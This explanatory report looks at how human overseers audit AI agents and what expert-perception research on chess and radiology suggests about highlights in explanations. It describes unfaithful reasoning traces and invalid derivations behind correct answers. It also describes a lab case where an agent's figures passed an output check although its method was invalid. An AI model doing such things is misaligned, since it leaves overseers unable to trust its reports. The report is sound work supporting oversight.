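# Expert perception and the design of explanations that human overseers can audit

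## What overseers check and what a highlight shows them

A human overseer, or reviewer, decides whether to accept what an AI system has produced or is about to do. Many of the systems now under review are agents, programs that use a large language model to turn a goal in ordinary words into a plan and then carry it out by running code, editing files or browsing the web. Developers often give the overseer an explanation along with the result. One common kind is the highlight, a mark indicating that part of the input text or image mattered to the result. Psychologists have studied for decades how skilled people perceive a chessboard or an X-ray, and their findings bear on whether highlights help overseers find mistakes.

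### Who oversees agents, and what reaches them

In everyday use, the overseer is usually the person who set the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among users whose occupation the company could infer, software workers were the largest group, followed by business and finance staff. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each prompt led to around ten actions. These users therefore mostly have to judge details they did not choose.

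Automated systems are taking over the approval of AI agents' individual actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. On most Anthropic subscriptions, an automated check now reviews individual actions by default, leaving the user to review the plan beforehand and the result afterwards. Other organisations use one language model to audit another.

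Some overseers will hold the role by law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). After a delay, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

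An overseer receives an answer, a trace and sometimes an explanation. The trace is the record of reasoning steps and actions that an agent shows its user. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), traces in current systems include the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots of the browser. Traces get long quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a run in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and auditing the run would have meant reading 7,230 words of raw log. Readers of long reasoning traces also begin in different places. Among the people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some started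 from the plan, some started from the key assumptions or results, and one looked for places where the model repeated itself. Several complained about the length.

A trace also may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects what the model relied on internally, and valid if its steps are sound reasoning. A trace is valid but unfaithful when the model reaches its answer by a shortcut and prints a sound derivation it never used. It is faithful but invalid when the model prints the bad argument it did use. An overseer who sees only the trace can check its validity, but checking its faithfulness requires access to the model's internals or experiments on the model.

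### Doing the task, predicting the AI, auditing its reasoning

Research on explanations puts people to work at three different tasks and often draws conclusions from one about another.

In the most common kind of study, people do the task with AI help. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole, sees the software's verdict, and decides whether to order a biopsy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten such datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on material such as skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos and news headlines. The score is how often the person's final decision is right. A participant can do well by ignoring the AI, or by following it blindly if it is good enough.

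In prediction studies, participants predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both a prediction study and a decision study on the same 24 photographs of plates of food. In the prediction study, people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, and guessed whether the AI would put the fat above a given percentage. In the decision study, they judged the fat themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation on the screen. Some explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who were predicting trusted and preferred the similar plates, while those deciding trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates. The experiment used a simulated AI and an easy subject,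 so it does not show that the two tasks always give different results, but it does show that success at prediction is not reliable evidence of good decisions.

Auditing means checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence and steps given, rather than whether it looks right. In this report, only auditing counts as oversight. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team went through the run, they found that the agent had used one heavily labelled fly to represent all the others. Its figures were accurate only because that fly happened to move at close to the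 group's mean speed, so the method did not support them.

Such cases need not be rare. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and Iyer (2026) trained models on synthetic school mathematics in which a program can check every step against the quantities a correct solution should use. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only in how the steps depended on one another. The models were trained for the study on one narrow kind of problem, so the rate does not carry over to commercial agents, but this kind of fault does matter for auditing.

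Asking people whether an AI's answer is right does not necessarily test whether they can audit its reasoning. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), participants read an AI's worked answers to maths word problems and classified each as right or wrong. Someone could do that by solving the problem on paper and comparing answers, without paying attention to the reasoning. To test auditing, an experimenter has to know where the reasoning fails. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) ensured this by taking sound chains of reasoning from a described scene to a moral conclusion and planting an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail.

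### Kinds of highlight

A saliency map is a highlight, computed from a model, that scores each part of the input by its effect on the model's output. To make one for the photograph of the mole, a program covers one small patch, runs the model again, notes how far the score for "malignant" falls, and repeats this for every patch. It then colours the patches red where the score fell a lot. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of studies up to 2022, lists other ways to make such a map, including methods that use the model's gradients (how steeply the output changes with each input value) or its internal attention weights. In all of these methods, the colours describe the model, so a map that shows red on a ruler lying beside the mole may be accurate even though the diagnosis is worthless.

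Marked phrases do the same for text. In several of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, and some conditions used highlights or a heatmap to show the words that counted most towards the software's verdict. The software added up a weight for each word, so the marks could be taken directly from its calculation. A paragraph of reasoning from a large language model doesn't come with a weight for each word, so a person or another model must choose which phrases to mark, and that choice can itself be wrong.

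On an annotated screenshot, a mark shows where on a web page the agent found something. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and a yellow mark might highlight the ticket price the agent used. The researchers made these annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, even where it was false. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed it as met. An automatic tool would do much the same with that trace, so a highlight can pass an agent's error on to the reviewer and make it look approved.

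Boxes on medical images are the simplest highlights. On a chest X-ray, detection software draws a box around a pale spot that may be a nodule. A radiologist can look inside the box and disagree, but nobody can dispute a saliency map just by looking at the image. However, the box doesn't explain why the spot is suspicious.

These marks all point to a place in the text, but many faults in reasoning can't be marked this way because they have no location. For example, the fruit-fly agent left out the average for each fly, so there is nothing to highlight where that step should have been.

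### How to score a reviewer

When a reviewer must accept or reject, and the experimenter knows whether each output is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Correct acceptance | Needless rejection |
| Output is wrong | False acceptance | Error caught |

For an audit, the experimenter must also decide in advance what counts as "correct", because the fruit-fly analysis belongs in the top row if it is scored by its final number but in the bottom row if it is scored by its method.

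Two rates summarise the table. H is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns the two rates into two measures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to human oversight, and Berger and colleagues score advice-taking in the same way as here:

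d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that every output gives the reviewer some impression of soundness. Correct outputs make a better impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold above which the reviewer accepts an output, measured from the midpoint between the groups. It is negative for a lenient reviewer and positive for a strict one.

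Suppose a reviewer judges 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, first without highlights and then with them. The numbers below are invented, and the last two rows show two alternative results.

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0 |
| With highlights, more lenient | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| With highlights, more discerning | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 |

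Both results with highlights show the same gain on correct outputs, from 69 to 84. In the middle row, the reviewer is no better at telling right from wrong and only accepts more outputs, including 19 more wrong ones. A study that tested only correct outputs could not distinguish the two results.

Accuracy can also mislead. If 80% of an agent's outputs are correct, the lenient reviewer's accuracy is 77%, up from 69%, with no gain in sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. When one output in five is wrong and a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a needless rejection, these factors cancel out and the best c is 0. At the same error rate, but with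 both mistakes equally harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.99 would make the most correct decisions by accepting about 97% of the correct outputs and 82% of the wrong ones.

The same reasoning applies to the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, which combines H and F. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful reviewer would approve about that many, so the rate alone is not enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who clicks without reading.

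Real people can score poorly on both measures. In the studies pooled by Berger and colleagues, when people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and leaned strongly towards keeping their own answer.

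Some papers count a caught error as the "hit", which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study where the overseers were language models checking restaurant recommendations. As the accompanying trace grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Across all five models, the share of planted errors caught stayed above 99%, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. Rates that close to 100% are hard to use in the formulas because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, so 10 acceptances out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11.

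It is unclear whether highlights suit the way experts check. Experts recognise familiar arrangements as whole units stored in memory, which psychologists call chunks and templates. A highlight on one element may show them something they have already seen, or distract them from the pattern that would have exposed the fault. It is also unclear whether expertise raises a reviewer's d′ at all. Someone who knows the field can notice that a step is wrong, but can also fill in a missing step without noticing and credit the agent with a reason it never gave.

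## How experts encode a position in chunks and templates

Psychologists have learned much of what they know about expert perception from one memory test. A researcher shows a chess player a position from an unfamiliar game for a few seconds, hides it, and asks the player to rebuild it on an empty board. Chess suits this work because ratings measure each player's skill and a researcher can rearrange the same pieces into a meaningless position.

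### Five seconds at the board

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, ran the best-known early version of this recall experiment in the 1940s, showing players a position for 2 to 15 seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster replaced 93% of the pieces on average after 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, who was still a good club player, barely reached 50%. De Groot also asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. The strongest players considered better moves than the others, but they did not consider more moves or look further ahead.

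Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a Class A player (a good club player) and a beginner. Each saw every position for five seconds. Some positions came from real games, and others were random arrangements of the same pieces.

| Pieces correctly placed after one look | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middlegames (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
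| Real endgames (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random positions | under 4 | under 4 | under 4 |

The master's advantage vanished on the random boards, so it could not come from a better memory in general. It also depended on the kind of real position. He complained about boards that looked "unreasonable" and about those taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. With nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, his score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised four of the nine games within a second but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he was not just remembering particular games.

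Chase and Simon wanted to know which pieces the players grouped together. In a second task, they left the position in view beside the empty board, asked the players to copy it, and filmed them. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance, so the pieces placed between two glances belong together. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated any longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

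To check this rule, they recorded whether successive pieces attacked or defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour or type. Of all possible pairs of pieces on the boards, 32% had none of these relations. The share was 3% for pairs that players placed from memory within two seconds of each other, and 26%, much closer to chance, for pairs separated by a longer pause. The pauses therefore seem to mark where one group ends and another begins. More than three quarters of the master's groups were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, the defensive cluster around a castled king, and other clusters of pieces of one colour.

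Three players is a very small sample, but Gobet lists other studies that found the same expert advantage for meaningful material in go, bridge, music, electronics, basketball and computer programming.

### From a pattern to a move

Chase and Simon explained their results with chunking theory, which later work turned into computer programs. In the theory, what the player sees passes through a discrimination network, a branching series of tests on simple features. Suppose White has castled, with the king on g1, a rook on f1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. One test might check for a king on g1 and, if there is one, the next might check for a pawn on g2. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds, so fifteen take about 150 milliseconds.

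The tests end at an entry in long-term memory that holds the whole six-piece group. Recognising the chunk means reaching that entry. A pointer to the entry then goes into short-term memory, which has room for about seven items. The pointer takes up one place however many pieces the chunk contains. To rebuild the board, the player follows the pointer back to the entry and retrieves the pieces.

A chunk can also bring a move to mind. In the theory, many chunks are the condition in a rule of the form "if this pattern is present, consider that action". For example, a bishop aimed at the pawn in front of a castled king may lead a player to consider sacrificing the bishop there. The player then imagines how play would continue to see whether the move works. This would explain how de Groot's grandmasters found better moves without examining more of them.

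The speed that the theory requires is realistic. Gobet describes an experiment in which players saw eight white pieces in common patterns on a small board for 150 milliseconds. The stronger players retained 6.7 pieces and the weaker ones 4.5. Learning is far slower, at about eight seconds for each new chunk. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs run from 10,000 to 100,000, and one later estimate reaches 300,000. All of these estimates are rough because they come from computer simulations of the memory test.

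Short-term memory has about seven places, so a player cannot store 25 pieces singly but can store them as five chunks of five. Chase and Simon expected stronger players to have bigger chunks and everyone to have about the same number. In middlegames, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, but over the whole recall the difference was modest, at 2.5 against 1.9. The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3. Multiplying chunk size by number gives about 19 pieces for the master and 10 for the beginner, including those they put on the wrong squares. The theory did not readily explain the master's extra chunks. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might be working out some of the pieces from general knowledge.

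### Why Gobet and Simon added templates

Later experiments were harder to reconcile with the idea that players hold a position in short-term memory as seven small chunks. When players had to wait 30 seconds and do another task before rebuilding the board, their scores fell by only 6 to 8%. The drop should have been larger if they were relying on pointers in short-term memory, because the second task would have displaced them. Even searching for the best move in a different position had little effect on recall.

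Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, examined memory for several boards shown one after another. Strong players can view four or five positions for a few seconds each and rebuild them with some accuracy, say 60%. A player who sees four boards of 25 pieces would then place 60 pieces correctly. At 2.5 pieces per chunk, the player would have to remember 24 chunks, more than three times the supposed limit.

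Bigger chunks would solve part of the problem, and masters do seem to have them. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon later repeated the 1973 tasks with different apparatus. The two-second boundary held up, but the masters' chunks were much larger, some containing as many as 15 pieces. However, an exact arrangement of 15 pieces seldom recurs, so a player who stored every such arrangement separately would need an enormous number of them.

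A template avoids this by combining a core, which is a large chunk that stays the same, with slots for details that differ from game to game. In the King's Indian Defence, a common opening, the core might hold Black's castled king, the bishop beside it on g7 and the usual pawns in the centre. One slot might hold the square of White's light-squared bishop, which is often e2 but sometimes d3. A template with five slots and three likely values for each would cover 3⁵ = 243 arrangements that would otherwise each need a separate chunk.

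In the theory, slots form with experience. When several branches below an entry in the network test for the same square or the same type of piece, that feature becomes a slot. A player can fill a slot in under a second, while a new chunk takes eight seconds. Slots can also hold plans or likely moves, which fits how masters describe positions. Masters tend to name the opening and say who is attacking where, and they seldom list pieces.

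CHREST is a computer program that implements the theory. It first builds its network of chunks and templates by scanning positions from master games. Researchers stop this training earlier or later to get networks of different sizes, which represent weaker and stronger players. For the memory test, the program moves a simulated eye over the board and sorts what it finds through the network. It places pointers in a small short-term memory and, where it has recognised a template, tries to fit further pieces into the slots. Every operation takes time on an internal clock. When the time runs out, the program rebuilds the board from memory, and the researchers compare its score and errors with those of human players.

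*Five Seconds or Sixty?*, also by Gobet and Simon, used CHREST to simulate recall after views of one second to one minute. The program reproduced the human results for both real and random boards, and its templates accounted for the masters' high scores after very short views. In *In Search of Templates*, Gobet and Jackson (2001) trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions, and compared their results with the program's. Recall and chunk size both grew quickly at first and then more slowly, as the theory predicts.

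### When a default value replaces a look

A slot may also have a default value, the detail usually found there. In the King's Indian example, the default for White's bishop could be e2. A player with only five seconds may recognise the template from the core, never look at e2, and still put a bishop there. In most games that will be right, but if the bishop is on d3, the player will misplace it, possibly without knowing it was a guess.

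Chase and Simon saw this kind of behaviour before anyone had proposed templates. Late in a recall, after long pauses, players often seemed to be working out where pieces "ought to be". The master did this more than the others. De Groot had calculated that a person could get more than 44% of the pieces right without seeing the board, by setting up an average position from master games. Chase and Simon tried to separate remembered pieces from reconstructed ones by looking for very long pauses followed by errors. They noted that this method would miss many of the master's reconstructions, because his were more likely to be correct.

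Filling gaps with defaults is the most worrying part of the theory for someone checking a piece of work. The better a person knows the usual pattern, the more often the default is right, and the less often they discover that they relied on one. A biologist reviewing the fruit-fly analysis, for example, might assume that the agent had averaged each fly's speed first, because competent analyses do. Whether readers of arguments fill gaps this way is a separate question with its own evidence. The chess experiments only make it plausible, since participants had to remember a board, not find what was wrong with it.

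### Rival accounts of the master's memory

The main competing theory is long-term working memory, which Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995. They argued that experts learn to store information directly in long-term memory, using a well-practised set of places to file it, called a retrieval structure. People who memorise lists by imagining the items along a familiar street do something similar. For a chess master, the retrieval structure would resemble a mental board with 64 squares. In support, Ericsson's group tested an expert who had memorised a 40-move game. When they named a square, he could say what stood on it in about two seconds, with over 95% accuracy.

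Gobet objects that a mental board should work for any position, including a random one, yet masters place only about 5.5 pieces of a random position after five seconds and about 17 out of 26 after a full minute. The theory can still hold if the expert stores whole patterns on the mental board instead of single pieces, but then pattern recognition explains most of the result, as in chunking theory. Gobet adds that two templates would account for the named-square results, and that nobody tested the expert on random boards.

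Gobet helped to create template theory, so his comparison is not neutral. But some support for chunks has come from researchers on the other side of the debate. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, found that among rated players, the size of a player's largest chunks increased with skill. They left open how such memories could explain large differences in playing strength.

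The psychologist Dennis Holding instead emphasised search. He argued that masters play better because they look ahead more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more general principles. In his view, they remember the gist of a position, largely in words, and need no store of exact patterns. Several findings count against this view of memory. Recall hardly drops when players do a verbal task while looking at the board, but it falls by more than two thirds when the task is visual and spatial. Moving a quarter of the board to a different place also makes its pieces much harder to recall, even though the relations among them stay the same, which suggests that chunks include the exact squares the pieces occupy.

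Holding's argument about search itself has stronger support. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reviews later studies that compared a wider range of players than de Groot had and found that stronger players search more. The difference is largest in complex positions with plenty of time. In simple positions or under time pressure, experts rely mostly on recognition. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet proposes that templates also help players search, partly because a player can move from one familiar type of position to another without imagining every move in between. An expert reviewer may likewise check carefully when a case looks difficult and there is time, but rely on recognition when it looks routine. A fault in routine-looking work would then get a less careful check.

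A third objection concerns ideas that have no fixed appearance. Chess players call a bishop "bad" when their own pawns stand on squares of its colour and block it. Two boards can both contain a bad bishop and have no visible pattern in common, as the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* illustrates. Lane and Chang (2018), in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, found that players who knew more about such concepts remembered positions better than players of similar experience who knew less. Template theory can partly account for this, because templates can hold plans and other abstract information, but the objection is still a good reason not to treat expert memory as a collection of pictures.

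The results for random boards are less clear-cut than the 1973 experiment suggested. Across about a dozen experiments with views of up to ten seconds, Gobet and Simon found that masters placed 5.5 pieces of a random position on average and the weakest players 2.6. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect a difference that small. The difference is a problem for theories in which experts remember only the general character of a position, since a random position has none. Chunking and template theory predict it, because someone who knows tens of thousands of small patterns will find a few of them by chance on almost any board. *The role of constraints in expert memory* tested template theory against another rival, in which the expert's advantage depends on how much of the game's normal structure the material keeps. The researchers showed 36 players positions randomised in various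 ways, and the results favoured template theory.

On present evidence, recognition of stored patterns accounts for most of a master's memory for positions, and conceptual knowledge adds to it. The exact number and size of the patterns remain uncertain.

### Outside a player's own openings

If expertise consists largely of stored patterns, experts should perform best where they have stored the most. Chess players specialise in particular openings, which lead to different kinds of position, so researchers can test this while holding general skill constant. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested expert players of similar overall strength on positions from their own openings and from openings they did not play. The players recalled some positions and solved problems in others. When the positions came from their own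 openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

One standard deviation is 200 points on the Elo scale, chess's standard rating system, and a player with a 200-point advantage has about a 76% chance of winning a game. Chassy and Gobet write that a grandmaster taken outside familiar openings would play only at the level of a master. That is a substantial loss, but a master is still far stronger than an ordinary player.

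The players also considered fewer lines, and followed each one further, in their own openings than in others. Part of the difference may come from knowledge that is useful only in a particular opening. Chassy and Gobet estimated from more than 76,000 games that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each of which applies to a single sequence of play.

An overseer's expertise may be equally narrow. An engineer who has spent ten years on databases may be much worse at reviewing an agent's changes to a web page than to a database, even though both are programming. Chess experiments can't measure how large that difference would be. Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues (2024), in *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators*, note that researchers have used chunking to explain expertise in air-traffic control and cyber security as well as chess.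 They also point out that in most jobs, unlike in laboratory tasks, nobody knows in advance which pieces of information a learner could group together.

Remembering a position also differs from judging it. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study of university students who were new to chess. Their accuracy at rebuilding real positions predicted their playing strength better than any other measure, but it accounted for 35% of the differences in strength, leaving most of them unexplained even in chess.

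### Relations on the board and marks on single pieces

In all these experiments, experts perceive a set of elements in a particular relation as a unit. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly players take in such a relation. Players saw a king, a queen and a pawn on a small board and had to say whether the king was in checkmate or only in check. They had to consider how the pieces related, because a queen next to the king may give checkmate if the pawn protects it, but not if the king can capture it. Experts answered in 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, and novices took about twice as long and made more mistakes.

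Some of these relations cover long distances. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the positions their master had seen, and in 11 of them he had grouped at least two of the attacking pieces together. These pieces often had no direct relation except that they were converging on the same king. De Groot thought a master's groupings could include empty squares that mattered to the position.

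Most highlighting methods, by contrast, score elements one by one. Suppose a white bishop on b5 pins a black knight on c6, so that the knight cannot move without exposing its king on e8. A saliency map made by removing one piece at a time may well mark both the bishop and the knight, since removing either would end the pin, but it would not show that the two are related. The pin also depends on d7 being empty, which this method cannot detect because there is no piece on d7 to remove.

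It seems to follow that a highlight showing the relation, such as a line from the bishop through the knight to the king, would suit an expert better than separate marks. This is an inference from experiments on memory and perception that did not test highlights, and it may be wrong. An expert may recognise the pin from two coloured pieces alone, in which case the line adds nothing. Single marks might also be useful because a mark on a bishop on d3 could make a player look at it instead of assuming that it is on e2 as usual.

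## Where experts look, and how a first idea narrows their search

Whether an expert learns anything new from a mark on a chess piece depends on where the expert would have looked without it. Eye trackers can record that. Only a small area at the centre of vision gives sharp detail, so people move their eyes several times a second to bring new parts of a scene into it. Researchers call the pauses between these movements fixations, and often treat them as a sign of what someone is thinking about. This is an assumption, as Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024) discuss in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*. A player can look at a rook while thinking about a knight, and can take in a good deal through peripheral vision.

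### Relevant squares within a few glances

Neil Charness and colleagues recorded where 12 expert and 12 intermediate players looked while choosing a move in five positions. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2014) reports that the experts aimed a larger share of their fixations at pieces that mattered to the best move. This difference appeared within the first five fixations, which take a second or two. In a follow-up, Reingold and Charness examined the first ten seconds of each attempt. Experts began with short fixations, which the researchers interpreted as taking in the position, then shifted to longer ones as they started working on the problem. The intermediate players were still making short fixations when the ten seconds ended.

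Relevant pieces might attract the eye for some other reason, such as standing near the centre. Sheridan and Reingold controlled for this by making two versions of each of eight problems. The versions differed in a single piece, a bishop in one and a knight in the other, and this changed which part of the board the best move was in. In one problem, White could give checkmate with a rook on the left side in the bishop version, but the best move in the knight version was on the other side.

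The 17 experts found the best move in 93% of trials and the 24 novices in 52%. Sheridan and Reingold compared gaze only in those successful trials. On their first visit to each region, experts made 2.2 fixations in the relevant one and 1.4 in the irrelevant one, while novices made about two in each. Over the whole trial, novices also spent more time on the relevant region than on the irrelevant one, so they found it, but later than experts did.

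A mark on the relevant region might therefore have saved the novices some time, but the experts could see that region within a few glances without one. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment saw a mark. It applies best to problems like these, which had a clear best move and fitted on one board. A reviewer can't take in a trace of several thousand words in a few glances.

### Looking between the pieces

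Experts also look at places where there is nothing to mark. Reingold, Charness and colleagues varied how much of the board players could see around the point they were looking at (*Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, 2001). Experts took in a far larger area at each fixation than weaker players did when the position was structured, but not when it was random, which fits the idea that they were recognising chunks. Someone who takes in a group of pieces at once may do best to look at the middle of the group, even if that square is empty.

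In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) found this pattern on a board of only nine squares. In one task, players had to say whether a piece was a rook or a knight, and in another, whether it was giving check. Novices tended to look directly at the pieces. Experts looked beside them and at the centre of the board, and still answered the question about check faster. However, the gaze results come from only 11 players. Each trial also began with a cross in the middle of the board, so the experts may not have needed to move their eyes.

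The pattern also appears on a real board. In *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024) had players wear eye-tracking glasses while working on eleven puzzles, from checkmate in one move to checkmate in six. Experts looked more than weaker players at the key areas and at the empty squares between pieces, but they made very few fixations in total.

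A mark on a single piece could pull an expert's gaze away from the empty square that gives the best view of several pieces together, or it could have no effect. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) summarises an earlier experiment that comes close to testing this. The board held a king and two pieces that might be attacking it, and a cue indicated which one the player should judge. The cue helped novices, who then had only one piece to judge, but it did not help experts. When only the uncued piece was giving check, it interfered with the experts' answers, apparently because they could not help noticing the check.

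This is partly good news for an audit, because an expert may notice a fault that lies outside the marked part. But these players had only three pieces to look at. In a long trace, an expert who follows the marks may never reach the unmarked part.

Less skilled people's attention may be easier to direct. In *The geometry of expertise*, Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2014) treated the opponent's last move as a natural pointer and measured how far from it the player's reply began, using 175,000 fast internet chess games at each of two skill levels. Weaker players were more likely than stronger ones to reply with a piece within about three and a half squares of the opponent's move, and to move the same piece twice in a row. This is only indirect evidence about attention, because weaker players may look at the whole board and still fail to find a good move far away.

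Experts' fast perception also depends on seeing the material in its usual form. Reingold and Sheridan asked 18 experts and 24 novices to find which of six miniature boards had two pieces giving check at once. Experts were much faster when the boards used ordinary chess symbols, but their lead shrank substantially when letters stood for the pieces. Experienced engineers might likewise lose some of their advantage when an interface turns a familiar log or code listing into a new kind of diagram.

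### First impressions of medical images

Radiologists also begin with the whole picture. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine found that expert radiologists could detect abnormalities in chest X-rays they had seen for only 200 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to look around. On the usual account, radiologists use this global impression to notice that something departs from the normal look of a chest, then search more slowly through the places that need checking. The chess experts' short fixations followed by longer ones suggest that they work in a similar order.

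In the slower search, radiologists can miss even a large object if they are looking for something else. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

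A highlight can bring a reviewer's eyes to a sentence, but the reviewer may still miss a kind of fault they are not looking for, as the radiologists missed the gorilla. Someone checking the arithmetic in a marked line could easily overlook its false premise. Missing the gorilla is not evidence that the radiologists were bad at finding nodules, since they had no reason to expect a gorilla.

Finding one abnormality can lead radiologists to miss others in the same image, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Researchers dispute its cause. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, suggest that an obvious abnormality may draw attention towards features like its own and away from the features of subtler abnormalities. They base this on a similar effect in chess, where finding a good move can keep players from seeing a better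 one.

### A familiar checkmate that hides a shorter one

In the Einstellung effect, a familiar first idea keeps attention away from better alternatives. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Suppose you have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and need exactly 100. You can fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people five problems that they could solve with this method. The next two could be solved the same way, but also by a shorter method. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for instance, the familiar method gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, but 23 − 3 is enough.

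More than 80% of people who had practised a longer method missed the shorter one. On a final problem where only the shorter method worked, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the longer method.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, point out that solving a few practice problems does not make someone an expert. They also found earlier studies of inflexible experts unconvincing. One had shown that bridge experts adapted badly to some rule changes, but the new rules made it a different game from the one they were expert in. Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested chess players on ordinary chess.

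They chose a position that White could win in five moves with a "smothered mate", a sequence that all young players learn. White drives the king into the corner and then sacrifices the queen beside it. A black rook has to capture the queen and then blocks the king's last escape square. A knight then gives checkmate. The position also contained a less familiar checkmate in three moves, which starts with the same queen move.

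The researchers asked players to think aloud as they looked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. Experts who missed the shorter, three-move checkmate then saw a control position with one black bishop on h5 instead of c6. There the bishop guards the square where the knight would give checkmate, so the smothered mate no longer works, but the three-move checkmate still does. Weaker players saw only the control position.

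| Players | Number tested | Found the short checkmate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
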